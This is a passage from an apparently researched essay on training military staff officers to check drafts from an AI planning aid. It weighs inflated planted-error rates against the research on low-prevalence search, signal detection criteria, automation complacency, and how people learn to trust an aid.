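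An officer on duty will get much less feedback than in training, which could weaken or even reverse the low-prevalence effect. In some tasks where people sort single items into categories without feedback, they widen a category as its examples become rarer. If she hasn't seen a real error for weeks, she might start treating clumsy wording as one. In searches, however, removing feedback has usually weakened the low-prevalence effect without reversing it.

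### Hasty answers and careful readers

The most direct challenge to the first experiments came in 2007, when Fleck and Mitroff argued in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* that observers had answered too quickly, and that many had seen the rare target but had already pressed the "absent" key out of habit. Their 20 participants looked for a tool among other objects in 1,400 displays. Half the participants could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

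| Share of displays with a target | Targets missed without a correction key | Targets missed with a correction key |
|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 10% | 4% |
| **10%** | 19% | 10% |
| **2%** | 31% | 10% |

With the key, prevalence no longer had a statistically significant effect, although a study with only ten people per group could have missed one. Participants used the key almost entirely to correct misses. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that rarity might not be a general cause of missed targets. They pointed out that radiologists take 30 to 90 seconds over an image, while their own participants answered in under three seconds.

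This objection explains some of the early results but not the later ones. In harder searches through luggage images, the effect persisted even when observers could call a bag back, and the radiologists weren't racing through displays. Eye-movement recordings also suggest that motor slips aren't the only cause. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019) reports that when targets are rare, people look at fewer objects in each image and more often fail to recognise a target they have looked at directly. A staff officer who takes ten minutes over a draft is unlikely to sign it by reflex, but she could still stop reading early, or look at a wrong grid reference without noticing the error, as some AFIRA users did with the nitrogen flow.

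Mitroff's later work found a strong association between how rare an item is and how often people miss it. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found those rare items 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Players also had fewer chances to learn what the rare items looked like, so expectation doesn't explain the whole gap. But the result suggests that the rate of each kind of error matters as well as the overall rate. If the model makes errors in 2% of drafts, divided evenly among five kinds, each kind appears in only 0.4% of drafts.

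### Aids that seldom fail

An older group of aviation experiments is closer to the captain's task, because participants had to notice when an aid had gone wrong. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people steer, manage fuel and oversee an automated engine monitor in a simple flight simulation. The monitor missed some malfunctions, which participants had to catch themselves.

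The monitor's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either 87.5% or about 56%, and switched between those levels every ten minutes for others. People with the constant monitor noticed 33% of the malfunctions it missed, while those with the changing monitor noticed 82%. When watching the engine display was their only task, people caught nearly every malfunction.

Researchers often cite this experiment, rightly, as evidence that reliable automation makes people complacent, but it also weakens the case for inflated error rates. Even the better of the monitors with a constant error rate missed one malfunction in eight. That is a far higher error rate than the captain's model has in use, yet people still overlooked most of the monitor's failures. Frequent errors alone did not keep them alert while they had other work to do. Varying the error rate helped much more, so a course that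 concentrates its errors in some sessions and leaves others with almost none may do better than one that spreads them evenly.

Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, tested the rarer case in which the automation fails only once. People were more likely to miss that failure when they had other tasks, and when it came late in a half-hour session. Both conditions hold when a wrong draft arrives at the end of a planning cycle while the radio is busy.

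### More errors or a higher rate

Arithmetic makes a strong case for planting errors. Without them, many trainees won't see the aid fail, and no instructor can measure how well they check. The low-prevalence effect adds less support than it seems to. Most experiments on it compared how people search when targets are rare and when they are common. They show that the captain is likely to become less willing to object once she returns to her unit, where errors are rare. They don't show that a course full of errors would prevent this change, although bursts of frequent targets have had some success as a remedy.

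Trainees may also benefit from the number of errors they see rather than the share. In *The Impact of Target Base Rate on Training and Transfer of Learning*, Madhavan, Gonzalez and Brown (2013) trained students to find weapons in luggage images. Weapons appeared in 100%, 50% or 20% of the bags during training and in 20% during the test. In the first study, each of the 36 students trained on 400 bags, so those in the 100% group saw 400 weapons and those in the 20% group saw 80. During training, the 20% group found 57% of the weapons, compared with 75% and 80% for the other groups. In the test, it found 72%, close to the 100% group's 71% and somewhat below the 50% group's 78%.

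Another of their studies showed every group 100 weapons in training, and the training rate made no difference to how many weapons people found in the test. However, people raised more false alarms after training in which every bag held a weapon. Madhavan and colleagues did not train anyone at a rate as low as 2%, so the result may not hold there. With that caveat, it suggests that the captain could learn as much about finding errors from ten wrong drafts among 500 as from ten among 50.

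Courses are unlikely to use 500 drafts, which would take 83 hours at ten minutes each, when 50 would take a little over eight. The main argument for a high training error rate is therefore that courses are short. That is a reasonable argument, but it doesn't show that 20% is a good rate in itself.

Checking an order also differs from searching an image. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) lists findings of the effect in searches involving letters, road hazards, luggage, mammograms and skin lesions. A screener who looks at an image for long enough may recognise a weapon in it, but a course of action can be wrong even if every sentence in it looks right. If one paragraph has the battalion crossing a river at 0400 and another has the bridging company arriving at 0600, the officer must compare the two and work out what follows. Rare errors may well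 make her less willing to do this, but the image experiments did not test that.

The prevalence of errors in a text depends on whether you count drafts or claims. If each draft makes 200 claims and a wrong draft contains one false claim, an aid that gets 2% of its drafts wrong gets one claim in 10,000 wrong. On the course, where 20% of drafts are wrong, one claim in 1,000 is false. A captain who judges whole drafts would find errors common on the course, but one who checks line by line would still find them extremely rare.

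## What does an inflated error rate teach?

A course with too many errors teaches trainees to object to the aid on weaker evidence. Medical students who practised on mostly abnormal chest X-rays found more disease in a later test than students who practised on mostly normal ones, but they also called more healthy chests abnormal. Where a missed error could kill someone, though, people should object on weak evidence even if errors are rare. A high training error rate may therefore give trainees the right habit, even though they learn it by overestimating how common errors are. Trainers can use signal detection theory to work out how large a shift the stakes justify.

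### The best place for the chalk mark

We can give each draft on the captain's table a score, x, for how suspicious it looks. Correct drafts score 0 on average and wrong ones score d′, and both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. Her chalk mark is a point on the same scale.

The best position for the mark depends on the error rate p, the cost of a missed error C_M and the cost of a needless rejection C_F. At any given score, she should object if accepting such drafts would cost more on average than rejecting them:

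p · f_wrong(x) · C_M > (1 − p) · f_correct(x) · C_F

Here f_wrong(x) and f_correct(x) are the heights of the two bell curves at that score. For curves of equal width, f_wrong(x) divided by f_correct(x) is exp(d′x − d′²/2). Putting this into the inequality and taking logarithms gives the score at which the two costs are equal, and that is where the mark belongs:

x = d′/2 + ln[((1 − p)/p) · (C_F/C_M)] / d′

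The midpoint between the two piles is d′/2. The rest of the formula is the distance from the midpoint to the mark, which is the criterion c defined earlier. This distance grows when errors become rarer or needless rejections do more harm, and shrinks when missed errors do more harm.

Suppose d′ is 2 and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. At an error rate of 20% there are 4 correct drafts for each wrong one, so the mark belongs at 1 + ln(4)/2, or about 1.69. At 2% there are 49 correct drafts for each wrong one, so it belongs at 1 + ln(49)/2, or about 2.95. A captain who learned the course's error rate and never adjusted would keep her mark at 1.69 when she returned to her unit.

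| | Wrong drafts caught | Correct drafts rejected | In 1,000 drafts in routine use |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mark at 1.69 (fits a 20% error rate)** | 62% | 4.5% | 12 errors caught, 44 needless rejections |
| **Mark at 2.95 (fits a 2% error rate)** | 17% | 0.16% | 3 errors caught, 2 needless rejections |

With the mark at 1.69, the captain makes about 52 mistakes in 1,000 drafts, counting both missed errors and needless rejections. With the mark at 2.95, she makes about 18. She would make 20 if she signed everything unread, so the course has left her worse off than if she didn't check at all, and even the best mark barely improves on not checking. That looks absurd to anyone who has worked with orders, and it follows from assuming that a missed error and a needless rejection are equally bad.

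The same trade-off applies to machines. *A multiview video–text model detects obstructive coronary stenosis* describes an AI model for detecting narrowed arteries in X-ray films of the heart. In the left main artery, where 7.7% of cases were abnormal, lowering the threshold without changing the model raised the share of abnormal cases it flagged from 51% to 87%. The share of its flags that were right fell from 68% to 32%.

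The better an officer can tell errors from correct drafts, the less the exact position of her criterion matters. Changing the error rate from 2% to 20% moves the best criterion by about 2.5/d′, which is 1.25 when d′ is 2 and 0.84 when it is 3. With a d′ of 3, an officer who kept the criterion that fits a 20% error rate would catch 17 of the 20 errors in 1,000 drafts and reject 24 correct ones, compared with 12 and 44 in the table, where d′ is 2. Teaching her to recognise errors therefore also limits the harm from misjudging how common they are.

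### A higher rate works like a higher cost

The odds that a draft is wrong are 1 to 4 on the course and 1 to 49 in the unit, so the course multiplies them by 12.25. The formula multiplies the odds of error by the relative harm of a missed error, so making a missed error 12.25 times as harmful would move the mark by exactly the same distance.

This gives trainers a respectable defence of inflated rates. Suppose a captain treated both mistakes as equally bad on the course and settled on the mark at 1.69. In her unit, that mark is best if a missed error is 12.25 times as bad as a needless rejection. If a needless rejection wastes five minutes, the mark suits missed errors that waste about an hour. An order that sends a company to the wrong crossing does far more harm than a lost hour, so by this reasoning a course with 20% errors would leave her too lenient. Inflating the rate would do harm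 only where it exceeded what the stakes justified.

Some excess would even be tolerable. The mark at 1.69 leads to less total harm than the mark at 2.95 once a missed error is about 4.8 times as harmful as a needless rejection. When that ratio is between 4.8 and 12.25, the captain is stricter than she should be but still does better than a colleague who knows the true error rate and ignores the stakes.

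The formula can also be used in reverse, to find how much worse a missed error must be than a needless rejection to justify an officer's habits. The lenient officer described earlier, who catches 80% of errors and rejects 10% of correct drafts, has the best mark for routine use if a missed error is about 31 times as bad as a needless rejection. For the strict officer, who catches 90% and rejects 20%, the ratio is about 78. A trainer who can roughly estimate this ratio can therefore tell which officer to hold up as an example.

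Past a certain point, being stricter helps little. *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening* reports that the number of cancers detected rose steeply until radiologists called about 2% of mammograms abnormal, and levelled off between 2% and 3%. The average radiologist in the study called 2.26% abnormal, which is within the range where detection levelled off.

### Counting the stakes twice

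The defence assumes that the trainee ignores the stakes while she learns the error rate. But trainers should, and probably will, tell her that a missed restriction on fires can kill friendly troops.

Suppose she rightly believes that a missed error is 12.25 times as bad as a needless rejection, but wrongly believes that 20% of drafts contain an error. Her mark moves to 0.44. In 1,000 drafts, she catches 19 of the 20 errors and rejects 323 correct drafts. If a needless rejection counts as one unit of harm, her mistakes add up to about 338 units, compared with 137 at the best mark and 245 if she had signed everything unread. Her checking therefore does more harm than not checking at all. If a trainee already takes the stakes seriously, any inflation of the error rate is too much.

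Inflating the error rate is also a crude substitute for teaching the stakes. A wrong unit designation in a supply table and a missing restriction on fires call for different thresholds for rejecting the aid's output, but a general expectation of errors lowers both. Trainers can in principle set each threshold separately by explaining the consequences of each kind of error, but explanation alone may not be enough, since the participants who followed AFIRA's false diagnoses had all heard a warning. In a classroom, neither missing an error nor rejecting a correct output has real consequences, so trainees judge how bad each is from the instructor's reactions. An instructor who praises every caught error and shrugs at needless rejections unintentionally teaches them that missing an error is worse.

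### The cost of looking

The formula treats the evidence in a draft as free, and an officer must spend time to get it. If T is the cost of a check, and H and F are again the shares of wrong and correct drafts she objects to, a check is worth making when

p · H · C_M > T + (1 − p) · F · C_F.

If the lenient officer takes ten minutes to check a draft and loses five to a needless rejection, then at an error rate of 20%, checking is worthwhile when a missed error would waste more than about 65 minutes of work. At 2%, that threshold rises to about 11 hours. If a missed error would waste a morning, someone who believed the course's 20% rate would check every draft in full, while someone who knew the real rate was 2% would check fewer drafts or only parts of them.

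At ten minutes each, 1,000 drafts take 167 hours to check. The lenient officer catches 16 errors in that time, about one every ten hours, compared with one an hour on the course. She may well decide that checking isn't worth it and stop, which would be the opposite of the excessive distrust that worries trainers. The criterion formula can't predict this because it describes only what she does with a draft she has already read.

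### Practice on X-rays

The most direct experiments come from medical imaging. Teaching collections contain mostly abnormal images, partly because medical schools have little time to teach imaging. In *Chest X-ray evaluation training*, Van Geel, Kok and colleagues (2019) tested how this affects beginners.

The researchers recruited 103 third-year medical students in Maastricht who had no formal training in reading chest X-rays. Each student practised on 20 images, of which either 30% or 70% were normal. After each image, the computer showed whether it was normal and, if it wasn't, gave the diagnosis. The students also watched a 23-minute video lecture, some before practising and some afterwards. Five minutes later they took a test of 20 new images, 60% of them normal, without feedback. Nobody had told the students the proportion of normal images in either set.

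| Practice set | Lecture | Abnormal test images found | Normal test images recognised as normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **30% normal** | After practice | 97.5% | 52.5% |
| **70% normal** | After practice | 89.1% | 65.2% |
| **30% normal** | Before practice | 96.7% | 58.3% |
| **70% normal** | Before practice | 89.6% | 72.8% |

Practice on mostly abnormal images made students find more of the abnormal test images but also raise more false alarms. Both effects were large enough that chance is unlikely to explain them. This predicted trade-off appeared whichever way the mix of practice images was skewed.

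Students who trained with the abnormal-heavy set were no better at naming the disease. They had practised on 14 abnormal images and the other students on only 6, yet both groups correctly diagnosed about half of the abnormal test images. The extra examples seem to have changed the students' readiness to call an image abnormal more than their knowledge of disease. However, the diagnosis score was not very reliable and could have hidden a modest gain.

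The group averages also allow a rough comparison with the formula. Practice on mostly abnormal images lowered c by about 0.5, a little over half the drop of about 0.9 expected from an ideal observer who believed the practice set's proportions still applied. If the captain moved half the distance from 2.95 to 1.69, she would catch 7 of the 20 errors in 1,000 drafts and reject 10 correct drafts. Her false belief about the error rate would then have the same effect as a cost ratio of 3.5, not 12.25. This extrapolates a long way from a result on twenty X-rays, but it suggests that the worked example overstates a course's effect on real people.

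After the abnormal-heavy practice, each student found about 0.6 more abnormal images in the test but also raised about 1.6 more false alarms. The practice was worthwhile if missing a disease is more than 2.7 times as bad as raising a false alarm. If only 2% of images were abnormal and the students kept the same habits, they would raise about 87 extra false alarms for each extra abnormality they found.

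Van Geel and colleagues recommend practice sets with realistic proportions. They argue that beginners make more false alarms than misses, so a shift in their criteria is unlikely to increase misses. But their own results contradict this, because the students who practised on mostly normal images missed about 11% of the abnormal ones, compared with 3% in the other group. Realistic practice sets therefore have a drawback too, and for a dangerous disease it could be more serious than the drawback of inflated sets.

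### More evidence from image banks

The Maastricht experiment repeated an earlier one by Pusic and colleagues (2012), who varied the share of abnormal X-rays in a practice bank for emergency residents, doctors in training who already had some experience with such images. According to van Geel and colleagues, the earlier experiment showed the same trade-off, with residents finding more abnormalities after mostly abnormal practice and raising fewer false alarms after mostly normal practice.

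Pusic and several of his co-authors later summarised that experiment in *Interpretation difficulty of normal versus abnormal radiographs using a pediatric example* (Boutis, Cano and colleagues, 2016). They report that residents missed more fractures when more of the practice images were normal, and that the best mix was between 50% and 70% abnormal. Trainers should not copy this range for staff courses, because any "best" mix depends on a judgment about how many false alarms a found fracture is worth, and on how common fractures are where the residents will work.

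The new study by Boutis and colleagues is a reason to choose the correct cases carefully too. They asked 130 people, from medical students to radiologists, to classify children's ankle X-rays from a bank of 234. On average, participants classified 76% of the normal images correctly and 52% of the abnormal ones, for which they also had to mark the right spot. But some normal images were among the hardest, especially those of younger children, whose growing bones can look broken. A staff course needs similarly difficult correct drafts, such as one with an unusual but legitimate boundary between units, because if all 40 correct drafts are ordinary, the trainee learns to treat anything odd as an error.

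A high rate can also change behaviour without any training. In *The impact of image test bank construction on radiographic interpretation outcomes*, Hardy, Flintham and colleagues (2016) had 18 working radiographers each read two banks of images. One was a conventional test bank, in which abnormal images are overrepresented, and the other matched the workload of a local hospital trust. The radiographers found 87.1% of the abnormalities in the conventional banks and 78.5% in the realistic ones. Their false-alarm rates were about the same in both, so the higher catch rate did not come with the usual increase in false alarms. The abnormalities in the conventional banks may simply have been easier to see. Either way, the captain's catch rate during a course with 20% errors will probably overstate how well she would do at a normal error rate, and trainers will have to correct for that.

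### A false belief about an AI aid

The captain judges both the draft and its source, whereas a reader of X-rays judges only the image. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, created a false belief about an aid's error rate without changing the aid. Their 94 participants decided whether two photographs showed the same man. An AI model offered its own answer, which was right about 93% of the time. The screen gave the model's accuracy as 95% in one block of trials, 70% in another, and unknown in a third.

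Participants' odds of a correct decision were 17% lower with the 70% label than with the 95% label when the model was right, and about 44% higher when it was wrong. Overall accuracy did not differ reliably between the two labels. People who believed the model was often wrong overruled more of its errors and more of its correct answers, as the formula predicts. The model gave only three or four wrong answers in each block of 48 pairs, so the 44% figure is a rough estimate.

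Participants got their false belief from a number on a screen, whereas trainees on a staff course would get theirs from experience. Research on the description–experience gap found that this difference can change the choices people make. The experiment still isolates the harm that trainers worry about, which is that people who underrate an aid reject some of its good advice.

### Crying wolf

People who have heard many false alarms tend to respond slowly to the next one or ignore it, even if it is real. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. The effect also applies to warnings from a language model that points out problems, such as conflicting deadlines in an order. If trainers plant many false warnings, the captain may learn to ignore the model's warnings. If they delete constraints from drafts, she may learn to search for what is missing. A high error rate can make her less careful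 or more careful, depending on what the trainers plant.

The captain can also raise the false alarms herself. With her mark at 1.69, 77% of her objections are right on the course but only 22% are right in her unit, where whoever reworks the drafts handles three to four false alarms for each real error. Sleep-deprived colleagues may begin to accept her objections without checking them.

She may not notice the change, because people often neglect base rates, giving too little weight to how common something is. Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, explain this with a standard example. A mammogram detects 80% of breast cancers and gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy women. If 1% of women screened have cancer, only about 7% of those with one positive result have it, and even doctors often give a much higher figure. The lenient officer has the same detection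 and false-alarm rates as this mammogram, so when 2% of drafts are wrong, 14% of her objections are right.

In an experiment by von Felten and colleagues, 46 people classified patients' illnesses with the help of an AI that had itself learned from an inflated rate. Its developers had trained it on too many cases of dengue fever compared with influenza and the common cold. The skewed model made it harder for participants to tell when to follow its advice and reinforced their own neglect of how rare dengue is.

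### Giving up on the aid

A distrustful captain could also stop using the model and write the drafts herself. Automation researchers call this disuse. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) contrasted it with misuse, or excessive reliance, and counted both as failures. Disuse can do far more harm than a misplaced criterion, because an officer who abandons the aid loses all of its benefit, while one who rejects 4.5% of correct drafts still benefits from the other 95.5%.

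In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance*, Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) had students look for camouflaged soldiers in slides of terrain with the help of an automated aid. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. The explanation increased both trust and use, even when the aid did not deserve it. A course that plants many errors without explaining the model's real weaknesses reproduces the conditions that led these students to distrust a good aid. Explaining those weaknesses could prevent this, but it could also make trainees too forgiving.

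People who distrust an AI aid don't always stop using it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that the wish to save time, reduce workload or avoid risk also affects whether people rely on a system. A captain with three drafts due by midnight may use a model she distrusts, and she may not use one she trusts on a quiet day. Medical studies suggest that attitudes still affect reliance to some extent. In the studies reviewed in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, wrong advice lowered users' trust in an AI aid, and people who began with a negative attitude towards AI were less likely to agree with its recommendations.

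### Practice with a language model that is often wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) varied a language model's accuracy during a short practice period. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with the model, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half of the time or never, depending on the group. The fifth conversation measured how much participants still followed the model.

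When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a model that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so the consistently wrong model was no less persuasive than the accurate one. Errors that trainers plant but never reveal therefore probably wouldn't teach people to check or distrust the aid.

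Participants tended to rely heavily on the model from the start, and their reliance fell only when they had evidence that it was wrong. A good record added little trust. By contrast, in an earlier face-matching experiment by Fysh and Bindemann, which Kokje and colleagues summarise, participants followed the AI more after a round in which they received feedback and all of its answers were right. They also made more mistakes when it was later wrong. Both results can be true if people start out trusting a fluent language model more than a bare prediction of "match" or "mismatch".

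Jones and colleagues tested much larger differences in accuracy than the captain's. In their first experiment, in which 123 students received feedback, a model that had always been right moved people's confidence towards its answer more than one that had been right half of the time, but the difference in how many people adopted its answer was not statistically significant. An error rate of 50% is far higher than trainers would plant. Fifty drafts give a trainee more time to learn the model's error rate than the experiment's four conversations did, but a course with a 20% error rate may still produce less distrust than the arithmetic suggests, particularly if instructors explain only some of the errors.

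## Does the distortion fade in routine use?

A false expectation about an aid's error rate should fade as people use the aid, provided they find out which of its outputs were wrong. If officers give recent drafts the most weight, a few dozen could be enough to correct the expectation. If they weigh every draft equally, including those from the course, it would take hundreds. On duty, however, officers may never learn that a draft they rejected was correct, so the false expectation could last much longer.

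### Two ways to update an estimate

The captain has seen 10 wrong drafts in 50, so she leaves the course expecting 20% of the model's drafts to be wrong, but in her unit only 2% are. We assume for now that she finds out whether each draft is wrong soon after she reads it.

She might keep a simple tally. After m drafts in her unit, she has seen 50 + m drafts in total, of which 10 + 0.02m were wrong on average. Her estimate of the error rate is therefore

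(10 + 0.02m) / (50 + m).

The error rate in her tally falls to 4%, still twice the true rate, when 10 + 0.02m = 0.04 × (50 + m), which gives m = 400 drafts after the course. The ten errors from the course stay in the tally, so she needs many correct drafts to bring the rate down.

Alternatively, she might adjust her estimate a little after each draft and let older drafts fade from memory. Psychologists describe this with the delta rule:

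new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate).

The outcome is 1 for a wrong draft and 0 for a correct one. The learning rate α sets how far each draft moves the estimate. With α = 0.05, one correct draft lowers her estimate from 20% to 19%, and one wrong draft raises it to 24%.

On average, each draft closes 5% of the gap between her estimate and the true rate. The gap is 18 percentage points when she arrives and 18 × 0.95ᵐ after m drafts. After about 43 drafts, 0.95ᵐ falls to 1/9, so the gap is 2 points and her estimate is 4%. The course then accounts for 11% of her estimate, compared with 54% under the tally.

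| Her estimate falls from 20% to | Drafts needed if all count equally | Delta rule, α = 0.05 | Delta rule, α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 63 | 16 | 81 |
| **5%** | 250 | 35 | 179 |
| **4%** | 400 | 43 | 219 |
| **3%** | 850 | 57 | 288 |

If she reads four drafts a day, she needs 11 working days to reach 4% under the faster delta rule and 100 under the tally.

The drawback of fast forgetting is that the estimate can fall below the true rate. About one captain in eight would read 100 correct drafts in a row after the course. With α = 0.05, her estimate would then be about 0.1%, a twentieth of the true rate. She would have gone from too much distrust to too little within a few weeks, and would be unprepared for the next wrong draft.

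### How people track an aid's reliability

People's estimates look much more like the delta rule than the tally. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, fitted eight models to data from 240 students who had classified ships on a map with an automated aid. For each ship, the student chose a classification, saw the aid's recommendation, and accepted or rejected it. The student then learned the right answer and used a slider to estimate the chance that the aid's next classification would be correct.

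Each student classified 120 or 160 ships. In all but one of the eight conditions, the aid's error rate changed without warning. For one group, for example, the aid was wrong in 40% of the first 40 cases and 25% of the remaining 80. The captain would see a much larger improvement. On average, students' estimates moved towards the true rate but lagged behind it, and had not fully reached it by the end.

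A delta rule with two speeds was the best overall description. A person keeps a slow estimate and a fast one, and normally uses the slow one. If the two drift far enough apart, which suggests that something has changed, the person switches to the fast one. This model fitted best in seven of the eight conditions, and the exception depended on a single unusual participant. In every condition, the tally was the best description for at most 9% of the students whose data clearly favoured one model.

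Because the captain learns at two speeds, catching an error sharply but briefly raises the error rate she expects. Suppose the slow rate is 0.03, the fast rate is 0.35 and the switching threshold is 30 percentage points, all close to the averages in several conditions. If both of her estimates have settled at 4% when she finds a wrong draft, the slow estimate rises to about 7% and the fast one to 38%. The gap exceeds the threshold, so she switches to the fast estimate and expects more than a third of drafts to be wrong. After one correct draft, the fast estimate drops to 24%, and she returns to the slow one.

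The average slow rates were between 0.01 and 0.04, so the worked example's figure of 43 drafts is too low. At these rates, an estimate of 20% would take between 54 and 219 drafts to fall to 4%. But a slow learner's estimate also rises less during the course. With a rate of 0.01, a captain who arrived expecting 2% of drafts to be wrong would leave expecting about 9% and would need about 127 drafts to get down to 4%.

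Some students hardly learned at all. A model with no updating best described 7% to 47% of those whose data gave a clear answer, depending on the condition. Strickland and colleagues suggest that some of them may not have been trying. An officer like these students probably wouldn't learn the course's error rate, and if she did, she wouldn't unlearn it in routine use.

The aid's error rate was at least 5% in all these experiments, so they don't show how people learn about an aid that is wrong in 2% of cases. The students also had no other tasks. Strickland and colleagues suggest that busy operators may stop tracking an aid and rely on their earlier judgment of it. If so, the captain's estimate would change least when her staff was busiest.

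A belief about an aid can also fade faster than the habits people formed with it. In the AutoCAMS experiments, participants kept up their extra checking even as their trust recovered. In the test one week after training, differences in trust disappeared sooner than differences in behaviour. The captain might come to believe the model is nearly always right and still send back as many drafts as she did on the course.

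### Bursts of frequent targets

Screeners who expect few weapons miss more of them, so visual search researchers have tried to keep screeners expecting many. Wolfe's laboratory did this in its 2007 luggage experiments by interrupting a long run of rare targets with short bursts of frequent ones. A course with planted errors is similar to one long burst of frequent targets.

As Chen and Howe (2016) describe the design in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, observers first practised on 300 X-ray images of luggage, half of which contained a weapon. They then searched 1,000 images at 2% prevalence without feedback. Among these, the researchers inserted ten blocks of 40 images at 50% prevalence, with feedback on each answer.

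With the bursts, observers no longer missed more weapons when weapons were rare than when they were common, but they also raised more false alarms. The bursts kept observers' criterion for reporting a weapon from shifting, while their sensitivity, or ability to recognise a weapon, stayed about the same.

Peltier and Becker (2017) report in *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* that, across seven experiments by Wolfe's group, only bursts raised the number of targets found at low prevalence. In another of the experiments, observers received a "speeding ticket" when they answered too quickly. They took longer but were no more accurate, possibly because they had already decided and were just waiting. A rule that the captain must spend at least ten minutes on each draft might fail for the same reason.

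Two later studies tested bursts on professionals. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, studied screeners, and Evans and colleagues (2011) studied cytologists, who look for signs of cervical cancer in cell samples. According to Chen and Howe, both groups became readier to report a target, during the bursts and in the rare-target trials that followed. Their sensitivity also rose. Chen and Howe think the bursts restored sensitivity that rarity had lowered in these tasks but not in the 2007 experiment.

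How long the effect lasts is less clear. Chen and Howe, citing other search experiments, say that it wears off over "a few dozen trials". But in the 2007 experiment, observers' average performance held up on the rare-target images that followed the bursts, and there were about 100 of these after each burst if the ten bursts were evenly spaced. An explanation that Caruso and colleagues give for the bursts may account for this. Observers received feedback only when targets were frequent, so they based their estimate of the overall prevalence on the bursts and had little reason to revise it afterwards.

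At four drafts a day, a captain would take a week or two to read a few dozen, but search trials aren't directly comparable to drafts. A screener can get through 40 bags in minutes, and the experiments can't show whether the effect fades with the number of cases or with time. If time matters too, the effect could fade after the captain has read far fewer than 40 drafts.

Trainers may not want the effect to fade if a missed error is bad enough to justify the trainee's strictness. Refresher bursts could maintain it, but a single block of 40 drafts would take nearly seven hours at ten minutes each.

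### When feedback stops

On the course, an instructor tells the captain within minutes whether each draft was wrong, but in her unit she may find out days later or never. Peltier and Becker point out that late or missing feedback is normal in real searches, because nobody knows for certain whether a bag or a scan contained something the searcher missed.

Losing feedback can change which way a person's criterion moves when targets become rare. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021), people saw coloured dots one at a time, ranging from clearly purple to clearly blue, and answered "blue" or "not blue" for each. Half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end of the range. This share dropped to 10% for the next 400, and the researchers did not tell people when this would happen. Everyone did the task once with feedback after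 every dot and once without. The analysis covered 51 people.

When blue dots became rare, people called fewer dots blue if they got feedback and more if they didn't, including some they would have called purple before. Their ability to tell the colours apart hardly changed in either case. A second experiment, in which 48 people sorted shapes that ranged from bumpy to rounded, gave similar results.

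Lyu and colleagues attribute the difference to what people can observe about their own answers. Someone who receives feedback notices that most of her mistakes are now false alarms, so she reports fewer targets. Someone without feedback can notice only that she keeps answering "no". She may suspect that she has become too strict about what counts as a target, and compensate by answering "yes" to doubtful cases.

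The same could happen to the captain. With her mark at 1.69, she sends back about 8 of the 50 drafts on the course, but would send back about 3 in 50 in her unit. If nobody tells her that errors have become rarer, she may conclude that she has grown careless and start objecting to drafts she would have signed on the course.

This is an inference, and other evidence suggests a milder outcome. In Lyu and colleagues' second experiment, people who first did the task with feedback did not become readier to report a target when they later worked without feedback. They seemed to keep the criterion they had just learned, which was cautious about reporting targets because targets had been rare. The captain would learn her criterion on a course where errors were common, so if she kept it in the same way, she would remain as strict in her unit as she was on the course.

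Search tasks resemble checking a draft more than colour-naming tasks do, and in most of them people become more cautious about reporting targets when targets are rare. This shift is usually smaller without feedback after every trial, and in a few recent experiments it disappeared. Caruso and colleagues cite two, on road hazards and cancerous blood cells, in which rare targets made people more cautious with feedback but had no reliable effect without it. The blood-cell result held for experts as well as novices. Lyu and colleagues mention a similar finding for fingerprint examiners.

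In a conference abstract, *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) reported signs of the opposite shift when people received no feedback. Participants searched for a letter T among Ls, with the T present in 80% of displays in some blocks and 20% in others. When targets were rare, the 106 people who received feedback missed more of them. The 98 who received none did not reliably miss more, but they raised more false alarms.

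These studies give conflicting results on whether people without feedback become somewhat more cautious, stay the same or become readier to object. The captain's criterion would adjust to the lower error rate only in the first case, and probably by less than it would with feedback. The 2007 burst experiment suggests that it might not adjust at all. Like the captain, the observers in that experiment went from frequent targets with feedback to rare targets without it, and their criterion did not change. Likewise, in Jones and colleagues' experiment with a language model, participants who never learned the right answers did not adjust to the model's accuracy.

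A unit would probably give her some feedback, even if it came late and covered only some drafts. Lyu and colleagues say that experiments still need to test feedback of this kind. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable effect of feedback summarized after each block of trials, so a monthly report on the model's errors might do less than an instructor's immediate correction. But all the data on such summaries came from one publication, which may not be typical.

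### Rejected drafts and missing evidence

The feedback that does reach the captain is probably one-sided. If she signs a draft with a wrong crossing point, a company commander may call to say there is no bridge there. If she rejects a correct draft and writes the paragraph herself, the battalion still crosses in the right place, so nobody has a reason to mention the rejected draft. An employer has the same problem, because he sees how well the applicants he hired perform but not how well the others would have done.

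People who trust an aid too much therefore see evidence of their mistake, while people who distrust it too much may not see the evidence that would correct them. Denrell and March (2001) called a closely related problem the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark about a cat that sits on a hot stove and then avoids cold ones too. Someone who avoids an option after a bad experience stops collecting the information that could change her mind.

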